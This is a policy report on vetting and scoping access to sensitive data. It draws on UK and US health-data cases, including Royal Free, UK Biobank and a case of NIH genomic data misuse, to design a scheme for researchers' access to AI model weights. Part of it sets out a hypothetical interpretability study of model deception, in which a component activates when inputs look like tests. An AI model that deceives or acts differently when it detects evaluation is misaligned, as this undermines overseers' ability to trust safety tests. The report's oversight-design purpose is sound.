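On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs a London hospital, signed an agreement with Google UK. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* explains that the agreement allowed DeepMind, Google's AI company, to process about 1.6 million partial patient records containing identifiable information. DeepMind was testing Streams, an app for detecting acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function).

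The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken data protection law. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists several shortcomings, including that the trust had not adequately told patients it would use their data in the test. The ruling was against the trust, which was legally responsible for the records, and not against DeepMind.

The ICO did not fine the trust. The law firm A&O Shearman doubted that the ICO could have, since a fine required a failure likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The trust instead signed an undertaking that let Streams keep using the data, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) recounts that the trust had to establish a proper legal basis for future processing and ensure that later developments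 complied with the law.

The hospital stood to benefit from a working app, so it had a reason to be generous with its patients' records. An AI developer would have a similar incentive if it gave an evaluator access in return for help with its product. Such a deal should go through the same panel as any other application, even if both sides are happy with it. If the evaluator could read customers' conversations with the model, the developer would also need to tell those customers.

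### UK Biobank and the insurers

UK Biobank's *Apply for access* describes a single vetting process for businesses, universities and charities. Staff check the researcher's history and employer, and scientists then assess whether the proposal is health-related research in the public interest. An access committee considers the doubtful cases.

In November 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had given data to insurance consultancies and technology firms several times between 2020 and 2023. The firms wanted to build tools to help insurers predict a person's risk of chronic disease. Das wrote in *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* that this broke a pledge not to share the data with insurance companies.

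UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, called the article an "extremely misleading account" of what the charity had told volunteers, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers' knowledge* (2023). UK Biobank maintained that all volunteers had agreed to let approved researchers use their de-identified data. A minister took the same position in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank* (2023), saying that the assurance given at recruitment concerned identifiable data and still applied.

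Metcalf and Sadowski's *Asserting the public interest in health data* (2024) observes that Collins did not identify a significant factual error in the story. The disagreement was over whether volunteers would have understood the assurance so narrowly, and whether helping insurers predict illness serves the public.

Metcalf and Sadowski argue that the main danger remains after data is de-identified. If a firm discovers from the data that people with a certain combination of habits and blood results often develop diabetes, an insurer could charge more to anyone who fits that description, including people who never joined the study, without identifying any volunteer. Their argument rests mostly on insurers' incentives. Predicting disease can also help doctors prevent it, and UK Biobank had allowed insurers to apply because it thought they might do valid research of that kind.

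According to UK Biobank's *Our global research community*, the access committee decided in January 2025 to stop approving applications from insurance companies, after hearing from its ethics committee and an advisory group of participants.

The new rule may be too narrow. It names insurance companies, but the Observer had described consultancies and technology firms that built tools for insurers. Read literally, the rule would let those firms apply again. UK Biobank once took a broader approach to tobacco. According to an old page from its website, quoted by Metcalf and Sadowski, approval of a tobacco industry application was "virtually impossible", and the same would probably apply to researchers with direct or indirect tobacco funding. A rule against using the data to price or refuse insurance would cover insurers, their consultants and the academics they pay.

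UK Biobank's next crisis involved hospitals rather than a company. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned it that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) traced three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the cases, the lead researcher said that someone not registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. UK Biobank's computing platform had no check on outputs that would have stopped the exports.

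UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through these listings, although its investigators had to rely heavily on the hospitals' own accounts. It closed the platform to all researchers and banned those responsible, along with their institutions. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that UK Biobank plans to reopen the platform in phases, with manual checks on downloads. By November, UK Biobank also intended to check researchers' and institutions' identities, qualifications and ability to manage data more thoroughly, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

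### What people accept

UK surveys have repeatedly found that many people are uncomfortable with companies having access to health records. Metcalf and Sadowski cite several, including a 2016 survey for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, and another from 2020. People were more willing to accept commercial involvement if it would clearly benefit a large population, for example through a new drug. They particularly disliked projects that would make money for a company and do nothing for anyone else. In one large set of focus groups, nobody counted economic gains as a benefit to society.

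These findings suggest that people attach conditions to commercial access and do not all reject it. However, "widespread discomfort" could describe a small majority or nearly everyone, and Metcalf and Sadowski use the surveys to support a case against insurers. People may also answer differently when a question mentions what society would lose by keeping companies out. In the 2022 public dialogue, many participants thought it was harmful to leave useful data unused.

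No such condition automatically applies to model weights, because the public did not supply them in the way that patients supplied their records. People might worry less about a company profiting from access to a model than about whether the company's research would make the model safer or easier to misuse.

### Safeguards and the problems they address

Approvers have several ways to let companies in on conditions. Each deals with a different problem.

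| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded purposes | Some uses harm people even if the data stay secure | Applicants can disguise their purpose |
| Duty to publish | A company keeps useful findings to itself | It may publish late or leave out the important part |
| Access fee | A charity or the taxpayer subsidises private research | The approver may come to rely on the income |
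| Benefit-sharing | A company profits from the resource and gives nothing back | What it returns may be of little use to others |
| Public register | Outsiders don't know who has access, or why | A vague entry can cover many different uses |
| Academic partner | A company lacks research experience or has nobody independent on the project | The partner may depend on the company's money |

A single entry in the register can cover many projects. medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, a campaign group's version of the official list, has one entry for hospital data under which the commercial firm Harvey Walsh reported about 97 separate projects in 2014/15. An outsider could learn from this that the firm had the data, but would have trouble judging whether each project merited access. A weights scheme should register every study separately, even when one firm runs dozens.

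Fees can give an approver a financial reason to approve applications. UK Biobank asks for its access fee only after it has approved an application, so it earns nothing from a refusal. Its conflict-of-interest policy, which covers its board, committees and senior staff, is meant to keep personal interests out of decisions, but it would not remove the charity's own financial interest. A scheme for access to model weights could charge companies the same amount whether or not their applications are approved, and let academics apply for free.

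UK Biobank requires researchers to publish their findings and to share the benefits by returning their underlying results for others to use. Companies sometimes contribute much more. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced that its machines would help to profile immune cells in blood samples from 80,000 UK Biobank participants, with the data eventually going back to UK Biobank for approved researchers. The announcement came from the company when the project had barely started, so it is evidence of the terms but not of the benefit.

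A commercial evaluator given access to model weights could return the probes it trained and the code for its tests. The next team could then check the firm's findings or build on them without starting again. The panel would have to withhold anything that could help someone attack the model.

An academic partner makes most sense when a firm has little research experience. A partner would be a poor substitute for supervision, since hospital researchers can misuse data too, as UK Biobank found. The partner should have the right to publish without the company's permission. Otherwise, the partner's involvement may only make the application look better.

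### Who pays the people who evaluate AI models

Applicants for access to model weights may have interests that health data bodies rarely have to consider. A rival developer might want to learn how the model works. A contractor may hope the developer will hire it again. A non-profit evaluator may need the developer's goodwill to do its work, even if it takes no fee.

Anthropic works with all of these except the rival. According to Reuters, it has given office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams to six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing a chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its models.

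A non-profit organisation can't pay profits to owners, but it can still depend on a developer for income, computing or access. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews.

An evaluator can avoid one conflict of interest by refusing payment from developers. It will then need donors, who may have their own opinions about AI companies, and evaluators without wealthy supporters won't be able to do the same. If the evaluator could not operate without free hardware, office space or computing credits from a developer, that developer could still put pressure on it.

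Commercial firms have a stronger reason to please the developer, because a critical report could lose them the next contract. If a firm earned 40% of its income from one developer, its managers would see the advantage of a mild conclusion without being told. A consultancy has a further conflict of interest if its other departments sell services that use the developer's models.

OpenAI's choice of evaluators shows how close these relationships can get. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use its own software to analyse OpenAI's models. Goodfire will report its findings mainly to OpenAI's staff, but will publish some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz comments in his newsletter, thezvi, that this looks a lot like contract work.

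Mowshowitz also cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is accurate, the refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire may receive another offer, and a sum that size would be far larger than a typical evaluation fee. Its owners could therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even if the people doing the assessment never thought about a sale.

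METR raises a different concern because it is working with two competitors. Its staff have broad access inside Anthropic, and its agreement with OpenAI covers OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Working with both makes METR less dependent on either company, but a careless employee could reveal one developer's methods to the other. METR could assign separate teams, but they would find it harder to notice a failure that both companies' models share.

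A weights scheme should deal with these interests before it grants access. Evaluators should publish what they receive from each developer, including credits, equipment and office space, and what share of their income this makes up. Neither the evaluator nor anyone on the project should own shares in the developer. They should not discuss a job, a sale or an investment with the developer during the assessment or for a year afterwards, and they should disclose any earlier offers.

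The evaluator's fee should be fixed in advance and should not depend on the findings. It would be better still for developers to pay into a common fund that the approval panel uses to hire the evaluator. A developer that disliked a report could not then punish the evaluator by taking its business elsewhere. Payments would have to be compulsory for every developer in the scheme, because developers would still have influence if the fund relied on voluntary contributions.

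### Whether to ban commercial applicants

A ban on companies would be easy to apply and explain. The panel would not have to guess a company's motives, and the ban might reassure people who object to any commercial access.

A ban on companies would have done little in two of the cases above. The actuaries belonged to a non-profit body, so the ban would have let their working party through even though it had a member from a reinsurer. The people who put UK Biobank's data on sale got it through hospital projects. Profit is also not the only bad motive. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that in 2024 a team promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have obtained the charity's data. The three sale listings and the team's claim can't prove that companies are safer than other applicants, but they show that a ban would leave serious risks in place.

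A ban would also exclude useful work. Four companies helped to pay for sequencing the genomes of all 500,000 UK Biobank participants, and other researchers now use the sequences. In return, the companies could work on UK Biobank's new platform from late 2020, while everyone else had to wait until September 2021. The deal made the volunteers' data more useful to academics, though some people will think the head start was too generous.

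A ban on commercial applicants would do more harm in AI, because companies hold so much of the expertise. It would shut out Goodfire and Faculty whatever terms they accepted. It would also rule out the bank's paid evaluation, even if the firm agreed to publish its findings.

Unlike other commercial applicants, a company that trains competing models should not have access to another developer's weights or activations. An approver can forbid an insurer to use hospital data for pricing and can audit its products later. But a competitor's engineers would remember how a model's internals are arranged, and the approver couldn't easily prove that they had used the knowledge. If the company suspects a safety problem, it could propose a study for independent researchers to carry out, without taking part in the work or seeing the results early.

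The panel would need to define "competitor" narrowly. Otherwise, a developer might apply the word to any interpretability firm that sells software, or to a university that trains small models for research. The exclusion should cover only organisations that sell general-purpose models or are building one to sell, and companies they control. The panel, rather than the developer, should decide which applicants fit that definition.

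## Setting the permitted scope and handling changes to it

Once a panel decides to admit an applicant, it has to write down exactly what she may do. In health research, this usually goes in a protocol, a detailed plan that the approver agrees to before releasing any data. An auditor can later compare the plan with what the researcher did.

### What a protocol fixes

The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), part of the UK's medicines regulator, supplies anonymised records from GP practices. Suppose a researcher wants to use them to study whether a diabetes drug harms the kidneys. CPRD's guidance says she must state her aim, specific objectives and main hypothesis, as well as which patients she will study, over what period, and whom she will compare them with. She would also need to define "kidney damage" by the diagnostic codes in the records, because the term alone is too vague for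 someone else to identify the same cases.

An applicant to CPRD lists the datasets she wants and justifies each one. CPRD sets no maximum number of patients, but if a dataset covers more than 600,000, it checks more closely whether she needs them all. She names everyone who will have access and every organisation that will store or process the data. If CPRD sends her a dataset, she must prove within 12 months that she has deleted it, unless she gets an extension.

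The UK Statistics Authority's 2026 draft criteria leave more of the project open. Applicants must name the researchers, request only necessary and proportionate data, and estimate how long the project will take, up to five years. They don't need a hypothesis, so our economist could apply without predicting her findings, but she would have to explain why she needs benefit records as well as earnings.

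A detailed protocol makes a breach easier to prove, but gives honest researchers more ways to break the rules by accident. CPRD allows for this by letting researchers finalise their lists of codes after applying, and by encouraging them to report departures from the protocol when they publish. It reserves the right to check published papers against approved protocols. It also publishes a summary of each study three months after approval, according to CPRD's *Study approval* (2026), so outsiders can compare papers with approved plans, though more roughly.

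### Changing an approved study

Researchers can ask CPRD to amend an approved protocol, and it reviews the amendment through the same process as the original. Since February 2020, CPRD has accepted amendments only for four years after the first approval, except for changes to the people involved. A team may continue its analysis after that if it has permission to keep the data, but any change of plan needs a new application. This stops a long series of small amendments from turning a study into one that would not have been approved at the start. The drawback is that the team has to apply again even for a minor correction.

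In 2024 the UK's Research Accreditation Panel agreed on a shorter form for projects that need more than five years. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the research team must justify the extension and have current approval from every data holder. The team can normally get up to three more years. If staff find significant changes or scope creep, the team has to submit a full new application.

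Some changes matter too little to justify a review. *Route B substantial modifications*, a 2025 list for UK clinical trials, counts a new primary objective as substantial but a new planned end date as minor. By contrast, the Confidentiality Advice Team's form for projects with confidential patient information lists a change of duration alongside changes to the purpose and the data, and researchers can't act on an amendment until they receive a final approval letter. An end date matters more when it also limits how long someone can use confidential records or access a model's weights.

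### Two kinds of scope creep

Scope creep can mean that a researcher goes beyond her approval or that a whole scheme gradually widens what it approves. In the second case, every project may still follow the rules. For example, OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing GP records, began with COVID-19 research and then opened to other subjects.

A scheme that gives access to model weights for safety research might start by approving a study of how to make a model cheaper to run, and a few years later use half its capacity for product development. Auditing individual researchers would not detect this change. The panel should have to announce a new purpose and hear objections before it accepts applications for it.

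Researchers who exceed their approval are a matter for enforcement, and a recent American case shows how difficult that can be.

### The misuse of NIH genomic data

In 2018 Bryan Pesta, a psychologist at Cleveland State University, applied to the NIH for data on about 10,000 adolescents from the Philadelphia area. He made three requests in about five months, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025). The first was to study sex differences in cognitive ability, and the second was to study whether ancestry predicts mental health.

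In the third request, Pesta proposed to compare methods of constructing polygenic scores, which combine information from many genetic variants to help predict a trait, and to see whether the scores worked equally well across ethnic groups. He would look at scores for schizophrenia and for educational attainment, which he also described as "educational attainment / intelligence".

The NIH's terms allowed him to use the data only for the project described in each request. In August 2019 he and three co-authors published a paper suggesting that genetics might partly explain differences in average intelligence between African Americans and European Americans. He had renewed his second request the day before without mentioning the paper, although a journal had already accepted it. He had also uploaded some of the data to a Dutch server without the NIH's permission.

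Researchers at other institutions complained to Pesta's university the following month. The NIH told him to stop work and explain himself, but it renewed his third request that winter. It did not announce its findings until May 2021, 20 months after its first inquiry. It found that his work on intelligence did not fit the second request, that he had shared data with an unapproved service, and that he had failed to report the paper. When he appealed, the NIH upheld these findings and added that one of his co-authors apparently had the data and refused to destroy it.

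The NIH withdrew Pesta's access and barred him from applying for three years. The university's provost called this the most serious sanction the NIH had ever imposed on a lead researcher. The NIH also told the university to make sure the data were destroyed. The university carried out its own investigation and dismissed him in February 2022. Pesta sued, claiming the university had punished him for his conclusions, and lost on appeal in November 2025.

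Pesta's lawyer argues that the third request allowed the research for which the NIH punished him under the second (Kelly (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). This argument has some force, since the third request mentioned intelligence and proposed separate analyses of white and African American samples. The court rejected it because Pesta had proposed to compare methods of constructing scores but went on to draw conclusions about the causes of racial differences. He had also told the NIH that he had not yet written about the methods. The court was deciding whether the university had retaliated against him, and the NIH was not a party. The ruling is therefore better evidence that the university had grounds to dismiss him than that the NIH read his requests correctly.

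The dispute would have been easier to settle if the third approval had listed the analyses he could run and the conclusions he was trying to reach. Two studies can use the same data and variables for very different purposes. In a scheme for access to model weights, approval for "research on deception" could cover either building a lie detector or training a model to lie more convincingly.

A second dataset came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a federally funded project that has followed children since 2015. In January 2026 the New York Times published a report on these data by McIntire (2026), *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*. In *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth*, the ABCD Study accuses Pesta of giving the NIH misleading information to obtain the data, using them for purposes outside his approved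 application, and sharing them with an unauthorised person. According to Derrington's *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*, he and his colleagues analysed data on home computers.

ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?* says the NIH has removed his access "now and in the future", which goes further than the three-year ban in the court's account. The NIH has also moved the study's data to a new platform that excludes anyone with a record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* acknowledges that some families were dismayed that nobody had told them earlier.

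### How approvers find out

Outsiders exposed the misuse of the Philadelphia data after reading a published paper. UK Biobank likewise learned from a tip-off that its data were for sale. Someone who misuses data and publishes nothing is much less likely to be caught. The Times report, quoted in nabwmt's *genetics and intelligence*, found that the NIH had suspended researchers' access in dozens of cases but still relied heavily on promises of good behaviour.

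An approver can more easily hold a study to its permitted scope when the resource stays in a secure environment, because an auditor can check the log of operations while the study is still running. A researcher could still run permitted operations for a forbidden purpose, which the log might not show, but the auditor could ask her to explain anything that looked odd.

Another weakness of relying on complaints is that people are more likely to complain about a study whose conclusions they dislike. Pesta argued that his critics wanted to silence him. The court found no evidence from which a reasonable jury could conclude that the content of his paper had motivated his dismissal, but it called the university committee's apparent failure to pass his questions to his accusers "concerning".

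If a study embarrassed a developer, the developer's staff could search the logs for a minor breach and use it to end the researcher's access. An auditor should check a random sample of all projects, so that critical studies don't get extra scrutiny. The panel should decide the penalty, and ban researchers only for deliberate or dangerous breaches. It should also publish each breach and its penalty, so that outsiders can see whether it treats similar cases alike.

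### Approving work before its questions are known

Approvers ask for research questions in advance partly to limit how people use the resource and to guard against chance findings. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real effects exist, she has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95²⁰). An interpretability team that tested 10,000 parts of a network under the same conditions would expect about 500 false positives.

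However, interpretability research often begins by looking inside a model to see what is there. Suppose the deception team finds a component that becomes active whenever an input looks like a test. This finding might matter more than the team's original question, but nobody could have put it in the application. If each new question needed its own application, the team would have to wait 50 working days, the typical time in the UK, before pursuing it.

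With model weights, an approver can achieve both aims without fixing every question. It can limit how the model is used by listing permitted operations, which stay the same when the question changes. The team can guard against chance findings by checking them on new inputs. The deception team can write more scenarios in a few days, whereas a medical researcher can't easily find another 10,000 patients.

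Approvers of health and statistical research have tried several ways to allow exploration. CPRD accepts exploratory studies that estimate something, such as how common a disease is, without testing a hypothesis. The study must have a "defined framework", and the researchers must commit to reporting the results as exploratory. If they can't define an outcome in advance, they may describe how they will arrive at a definition. But CPRD also excludes "data mining", and reviewers may disagree about where exploration ends and data mining begins, so a cautious applicant may invent a hypothesis.

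Organisations with a licence for multiple studies can also run feasibility studies without submitting each one for review. These studies may use only GP records and produce only descriptive results, with no significance tests. They must help plan a future study in public health, care planning or health economics. The organisations must keep a log, which CPRD may audit at any time.

A similar arrangement would suit a first look at a model's activations, but CPRD generally requires the results to stay inside the organisation unless CPRD has approved the study. If the same rule applied to model weights, an evaluator could find a serious problem and tell nobody. A scheme for model weights should at least send the logs to the panel and publish them after a delay.

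In May 2025 the UK's Research Accreditation Panel accredited the government study of business growth as an "exploratory project", so work could start with ONS data alone while HMRC had not yet agreed to the study. According to the UK Statistics Authority, panel members thought the application should have included more research questions and explained its links to an earlier project by the same lead researcher. They also warned that future applicants with broad projects would need to provide more information.

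The "exploratory" label let the panel approve a limited start to a project whose plan was incomplete. But the minutes don't set out what an exploratory project may do, or when it must become an ordinary one. Without such rules, an applicant could use the label to get a vague proposal accepted. An exploratory project should get a shorter period and fewer permissions than an ordinary one, and should have to produce specific questions by the end of that period.

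At the same meeting, the panel accredited an NHS England programme on health, work and inequalities and discussed a framework for accrediting programmes of research. Accrediting a programme could spare a team from applying separately for every related study, which suits work in which each result determines the next step. However, a programme's purpose can be so broad that almost any later study fits it. A government department is also more likely to be able to plan a programme than a researcher working alone, and the public may learn less about each study.

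The draft framework for programmes used milestones, and the panel rightly asked for an approval process to run alongside them. The panel can see from milestone reports what the researchers have done, but it also needs the power to stop them from going further.

Staged approval applies the same approach to a single project. The deception team might first get permission to read activations, then return to the panel before ablating anything. Each review takes time, though, and the team might exaggerate its early results to secure the next stage. If the developer saw those results, it could press the panel to stop the study just as it became embarrassing. The panel should therefore base its decision on the log and the plan for the next stage, not on whether the early findings are welcome. Work on the current stage should continue during the review.

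### An illustrative scope for the deception study

The scope below is a hypothetical one for the university team's deception study. An embedded evaluator negotiates its scope with the developer, but in this example the panel would set the scope after hearing from the team and the developer.

| Term | Illustrative scope |
|---|---|
| Questions | Which activations distinguish deliberate falsehoods from mistakes? Does ablating the parts involved reduce deliberate falsehoods? |
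| People | Four named and accredited researchers |
| Model | One fixed version, which the developer must keep available until the study ends |
| Inputs | 4,000 scenarios that the panel has seen |
| Permitted operations | Run the model, read and store activations inside the environment, train probes on them, make temporary ablations |
| Forbidden operations | Copy weights or raw activations out, fine-tune the model, search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, use customers' conversations |
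| Compute limit | 5,000 chip-hours, of which 2,000 are for exploration |
| Outputs | Tables, charts and analysis code, after an output check |
| End date | 12 months after access begins, with all stored activations deleted within another 30 days |

The team could justify the compute limit with a short calculation. It plans to run each of the 4,000 scenarios on the unaltered model and on 50 ablated versions, which makes 204,000 runs. If each run takes five seconds on a server with eight chips, it uses 40 chip-seconds, and the whole experiment takes about 2,270 chip-hours. Adding 700 for repeats and mistakes brings the total to about 3,000. The remaining 2,000 chip-hours in the limit would let the team follow up unexpected results.

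A compute limit controls costs and makes it harder to run a large unapproved experiment unnoticed. It is a poor defence against harmful fine-tuning, which needs little compute, so the scope forbids all fine-tuning.

The team could use the exploratory hours to investigate any unexpected result, including the component that responds to tests, as long as it used only permitted operations and harmless inputs. It would have to log what it was looking for each time and label the results as exploratory when it published them. It would also set aside 1,000 of the scenarios at the start and use them only to confirm what it had found in the others.

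The developer would have to keep one version of the model available because it could otherwise end an unwelcome study by retiring the model. If a security problem made that impossible, the team should get equivalent access to the replacement.

The team would need to know in advance which changes it could make on its own.

| Subject of the change | Notice is enough | Fresh approval |
|---|---|---|
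| People | Someone leaves, or another accredited researcher joins | Another organisation joins or starts funding the study |
| Questions | Following up an unexpected result within the exploratory hours | Adding a new main question |
| Methods | Using a different probe or statistical test | Using an operation that is not on the permitted list |
| Inputs | Rewording scenarios or adding similar ones | Adding scenarios about weapons, cyberattacks or other dangerous subjects |
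| Compute | Moving hours between planned experiments | Exceeding either compute limit |
| Model | Restarting the same version after a fault | Switching to another version, unless the developer has withdrawn the original |
| Outputs | Exporting more tables or charts of the same kind | Exporting a probe or any other file derived from activations |
| End date | One extension of up to three months, within the compute limit | Any longer extension |

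The team would give notice before making a change, and the panel's staff would have two working days to object if they thought it needed approval. This delay is short enough for routine work but would give staff time to check, for example, that a new member's accreditation was still valid.

When a change needed fresh approval, the panel would review only that change and answer within ten working days, while the rest of the study continued. If the panel missed the deadline, the change would still have to wait, since a risky experiment should not go ahead just because the panel is busy. The panel should publish how often it misses the deadline.

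At first, these rules are likely to make the study too slow, and researchers are likely to spend time arguing about which column a change belongs in. The panel could reduce both problems by publishing its decisions on doubtful cases and by moving a type of change into the notice column once it has approved that type several times without trouble.

### Dangerous findings outside the remit

Suppose the team ablates a component to study deception and the model starts giving detailed instructions for making a toxin. The team's scope does not cover weapons, and there might be no one on the team who knows whether the instructions would work. Investigating further would exceed their approval and might produce something more dangerous, but if they ignored the finding, the developer might never learn about it.

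According to the University of Hertfordshire (2024), when an unexpected safety concern requires an immediate change to a UK health study other than a drug trial, the lead researcher can act first but must notify the ethics committee immediately, and within three days at the latest. In a drug trial, the researcher must discuss the change with the medicines regulator as soon as possible and submit a formal amendment within three days.

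The deception team could follow a similar rule. It would stop the experiment that produced the instructions and leave the record inside the secure environment. It would not try to improve the instructions, repeat the experiment with other toxins or discuss the details with colleagues outside the team. It would tell the panel and a named security contact at the developer the same day, and send both a written report within three days.

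The panel would then ask a biologist to assess the record. If the instructions could help someone cause serious harm, the panel might approve a small follow-up study by people with the right expertise, and the developer would check whether users of the public version could get the same result. The deception study could continue without the ablation that caused the problem, unless the panel thought other ablations might have the same effect.

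The team should not be punished for a discovery it made while using permitted operations and reported promptly. Otherwise, researchers would have a reason to ignore anything outside their approved scope. The developer would also need a deadline for replying to the report, and the panel should be able to inform the relevant public authority itself if the developer does nothing.

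## Making every analysis public: the OpenSAFELY model

The deception team's scope would be easier to enforce if outsiders could see what the team ran. OpenSAFELY, the platform for analysing English GP records, publishes a record of every analysis that researchers run on patient data, and later publishes the code. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford builds the software, and NHS England is legally responsible for the service.

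### How an analysis runs

The software runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two largest suppliers of GP record systems. The records stay there, and researchers never see them. OpenSAFELY treats records as identifiable even without names, because someone could find a celebrity's record by searching for facts that are already public.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two blood thinners in people with kidney disease. She writes code in a query language called ehrQL to select the patients and variables, then writes her statistical analysis in a standard language such as R or Python. She tests both on dummy data, randomly generated records with the same structure as the real ones, so she can check whether her code works but can't learn anything about the drugs.

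She then submits the code. The platform runs it on the real records and adds an entry to a public log. She can view the resulting tables, charts and error messages inside the secure environment. To take a table out, she has to explain what it contains and how she has protected patients' privacy, and two trained checkers must approve it. They deal with most requests in under seven days.

She may keep her code private while she develops the analysis, but she has to publish it when she shares her results. If she never finishes, the code must still become public within 12 months of running on real data.

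By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects and over 100 published outputs, according to OpenSAFELY (2026). It covers the GP records of tens of millions of patients, but researchers may not be able to use all of these records. As of January 2026, Optum's were closed to research pending a funding agreement between the company and NHS England. TPP's records are a large resource on their own. *Trends, variation, and clinical characteristics of recipients of antiviral drugs* used them to study 23.4 million people.

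### What an outsider can check

Each entry in OpenSAFELY's *Event log* lists the researcher, her organisation, the project, when the run started and whether it succeeded. Once the code is public, anyone who can read it can check which patients and variables the researcher used, and whether her paper reports the analysis she ran. They can also see every earlier version she ran, which might show that a striking result came from the thirtieth attempt. OpenSAFELY says that other secure environments, by contrast, publish only a list of approved projects.

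The model leaves gaps in what outsiders can check. The log entry appears immediately, but the code may not appear for up to a year, and until then an outsider can see that someone ran an analysis but not what it did. Results that the researcher never releases stay inside the environment. Anyone can inspect OpenSAFELY's own software, but an outsider has to trust that TPP's servers run the same version and log every job. Rerunning a researcher's published code on the real records would require an approved project and, for research on subjects other than COVID-19, a £25,000 fee.

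The code shows what the researcher calculated, but somebody still has to compare it with the approved purpose, and two people may disagree about whether it fits. OpenSAFELY therefore goes too far in claiming that this openness lets the public be sure researchers have kept to their approved purposes.

### Who approves the projects

The Bennett Institute checks that each application is complete and feasible, and NHS England decides who gets access (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY news*, 2026). The log plays no part in that decision. For subjects other than COVID-19, NHS England takes advice from its Advisory Group for Data and from a Profession Advisory Group. The Profession Advisory Group has one representative from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, and one from the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the professional body for GPs. An NHS England employee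 chairs this group but has no say over its advice.

OpenSAFELY publishes the applicants' summary of each project. The *Profession Advisory Group (PAG) Terms of Reference (ToR)* also require NHS England to publish the group's advice within a month.

Some of this advice covers things that the code doesn't show. In August 2026, the group supported a plan by Camden council in London to measure end-of-life care. NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026) records the group's warning that GP practices are no longer paid to keep a register of palliative patients. A gap in the data might therefore mean that nobody had recorded the care, not that the patient had received none.

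### From COVID-19 to other subjects

OpenSAFELY began in 2020 under emergency regulations that let NHS England use GP records to respond to the pandemic. According to OpenSAFELY's *Projects*, the first 155 projects ran under these regulations and could include patients who had registered a "type 1" opt-out, which normally keeps a person's GP records out of research and planning. In June 2023, the service moved to a different legal basis, the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020. New projects then had to respect these opt-outs, but 97 unfinished existing projects could continue on the old terms.

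The purpose was still COVID-19, but it was being interpreted broadly. NHS England, which approves the projects, ran one on ADHD diagnosis before and after the pandemic. The Bennett Institute ran another on how pathology tests are recorded in the platform's data. Almost any question about health care becomes a COVID-19 question if the researcher compares the years before and after 2020. The pandemic did disrupt most services, and the titles are not proof that anyone broke the rules, but a whole scheme's scope can gradually widen in this way.

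GPs' representatives strongly influenced the later, formal change. In a letter supporting wider use, the BMA (2022) asked for a clear legal basis and a continuing, funded role for the profession in approving analyses. The Joint GP IT Committee (2023), which represents the BMA and the RCGP, added more detailed conditions. GP practices had to remain legally responsible for their own patients' records, the profession had to be able to challenge every application, and normally only anonymous, aggregated results could leave the service. Research also had to go through ethics review, and the service had to respect opt-outs in line with existing policy.

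The health secretary issued new Directions in June 2025. Gray (2025) told NHS England's board in *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* that they allow research, clinical audit, service evaluation and health surveillance on any health topic. Projects for planning, commissioning or public health need case-by-case agreement from the government, NHS England and the GPs' committee. The Directions expire on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends them.

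NHS England then told practices to instruct their software suppliers to make the data available. By January 2026, over 80% of practices had agreed to activate the service, according to OpenSAFELY (2026), and applications opened the following month.

On balance, the health secretary changed the purpose openly, through a new legal instrument that listed the permitted uses and had an end date. The GPs' bodies had already set out their conditions in writing.

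The process still had weaknesses. The GPs' bodies saw drafts in confidence and reported "no surprises" (Joint GP IT Committee (2024)), but that didn't help patients who hadn't seen them. The BMA's letter cites a citizens' jury, a small group of the public who heard evidence about the platform. Of the jurors, 87% thought OpenSAFELY should continue for as long as it was valuable, provided that an independent group of experts and lay people made that decision, but the health secretary made it instead.

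Some rules were also unsettled when the service opened. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2026) show that in April 2026 the Advisory Group for Data was still asking for updates on opt-outs and on who was legally responsible for the data. The ethics condition is unclear too. NHS England's *OpenSAFELY COVID-19 and Data Analytics services* requires approval for research from a national Health Research Authority committee, whereas OpenSAFELY's application form asks for review by an institution's own board, such as a university committee.

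### What a public log replaces

A public log lets outsiders check what researchers did instead of taking their word for it. In the NIH case, critics had to infer what the researcher had done from a published paper. If the analysis had run on a platform like OpenSAFELY, they could have compared the code with the approved request. Knowing from the start that they could do this might also have deterred the researcher.

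However, the log exposes misuse only after it has happened. If an analysis helps an insurer avoid people who are likely to fall ill, publishing the code won't undo the harm and may help other insurers do the same. Someone has to stop such a project before it runs.

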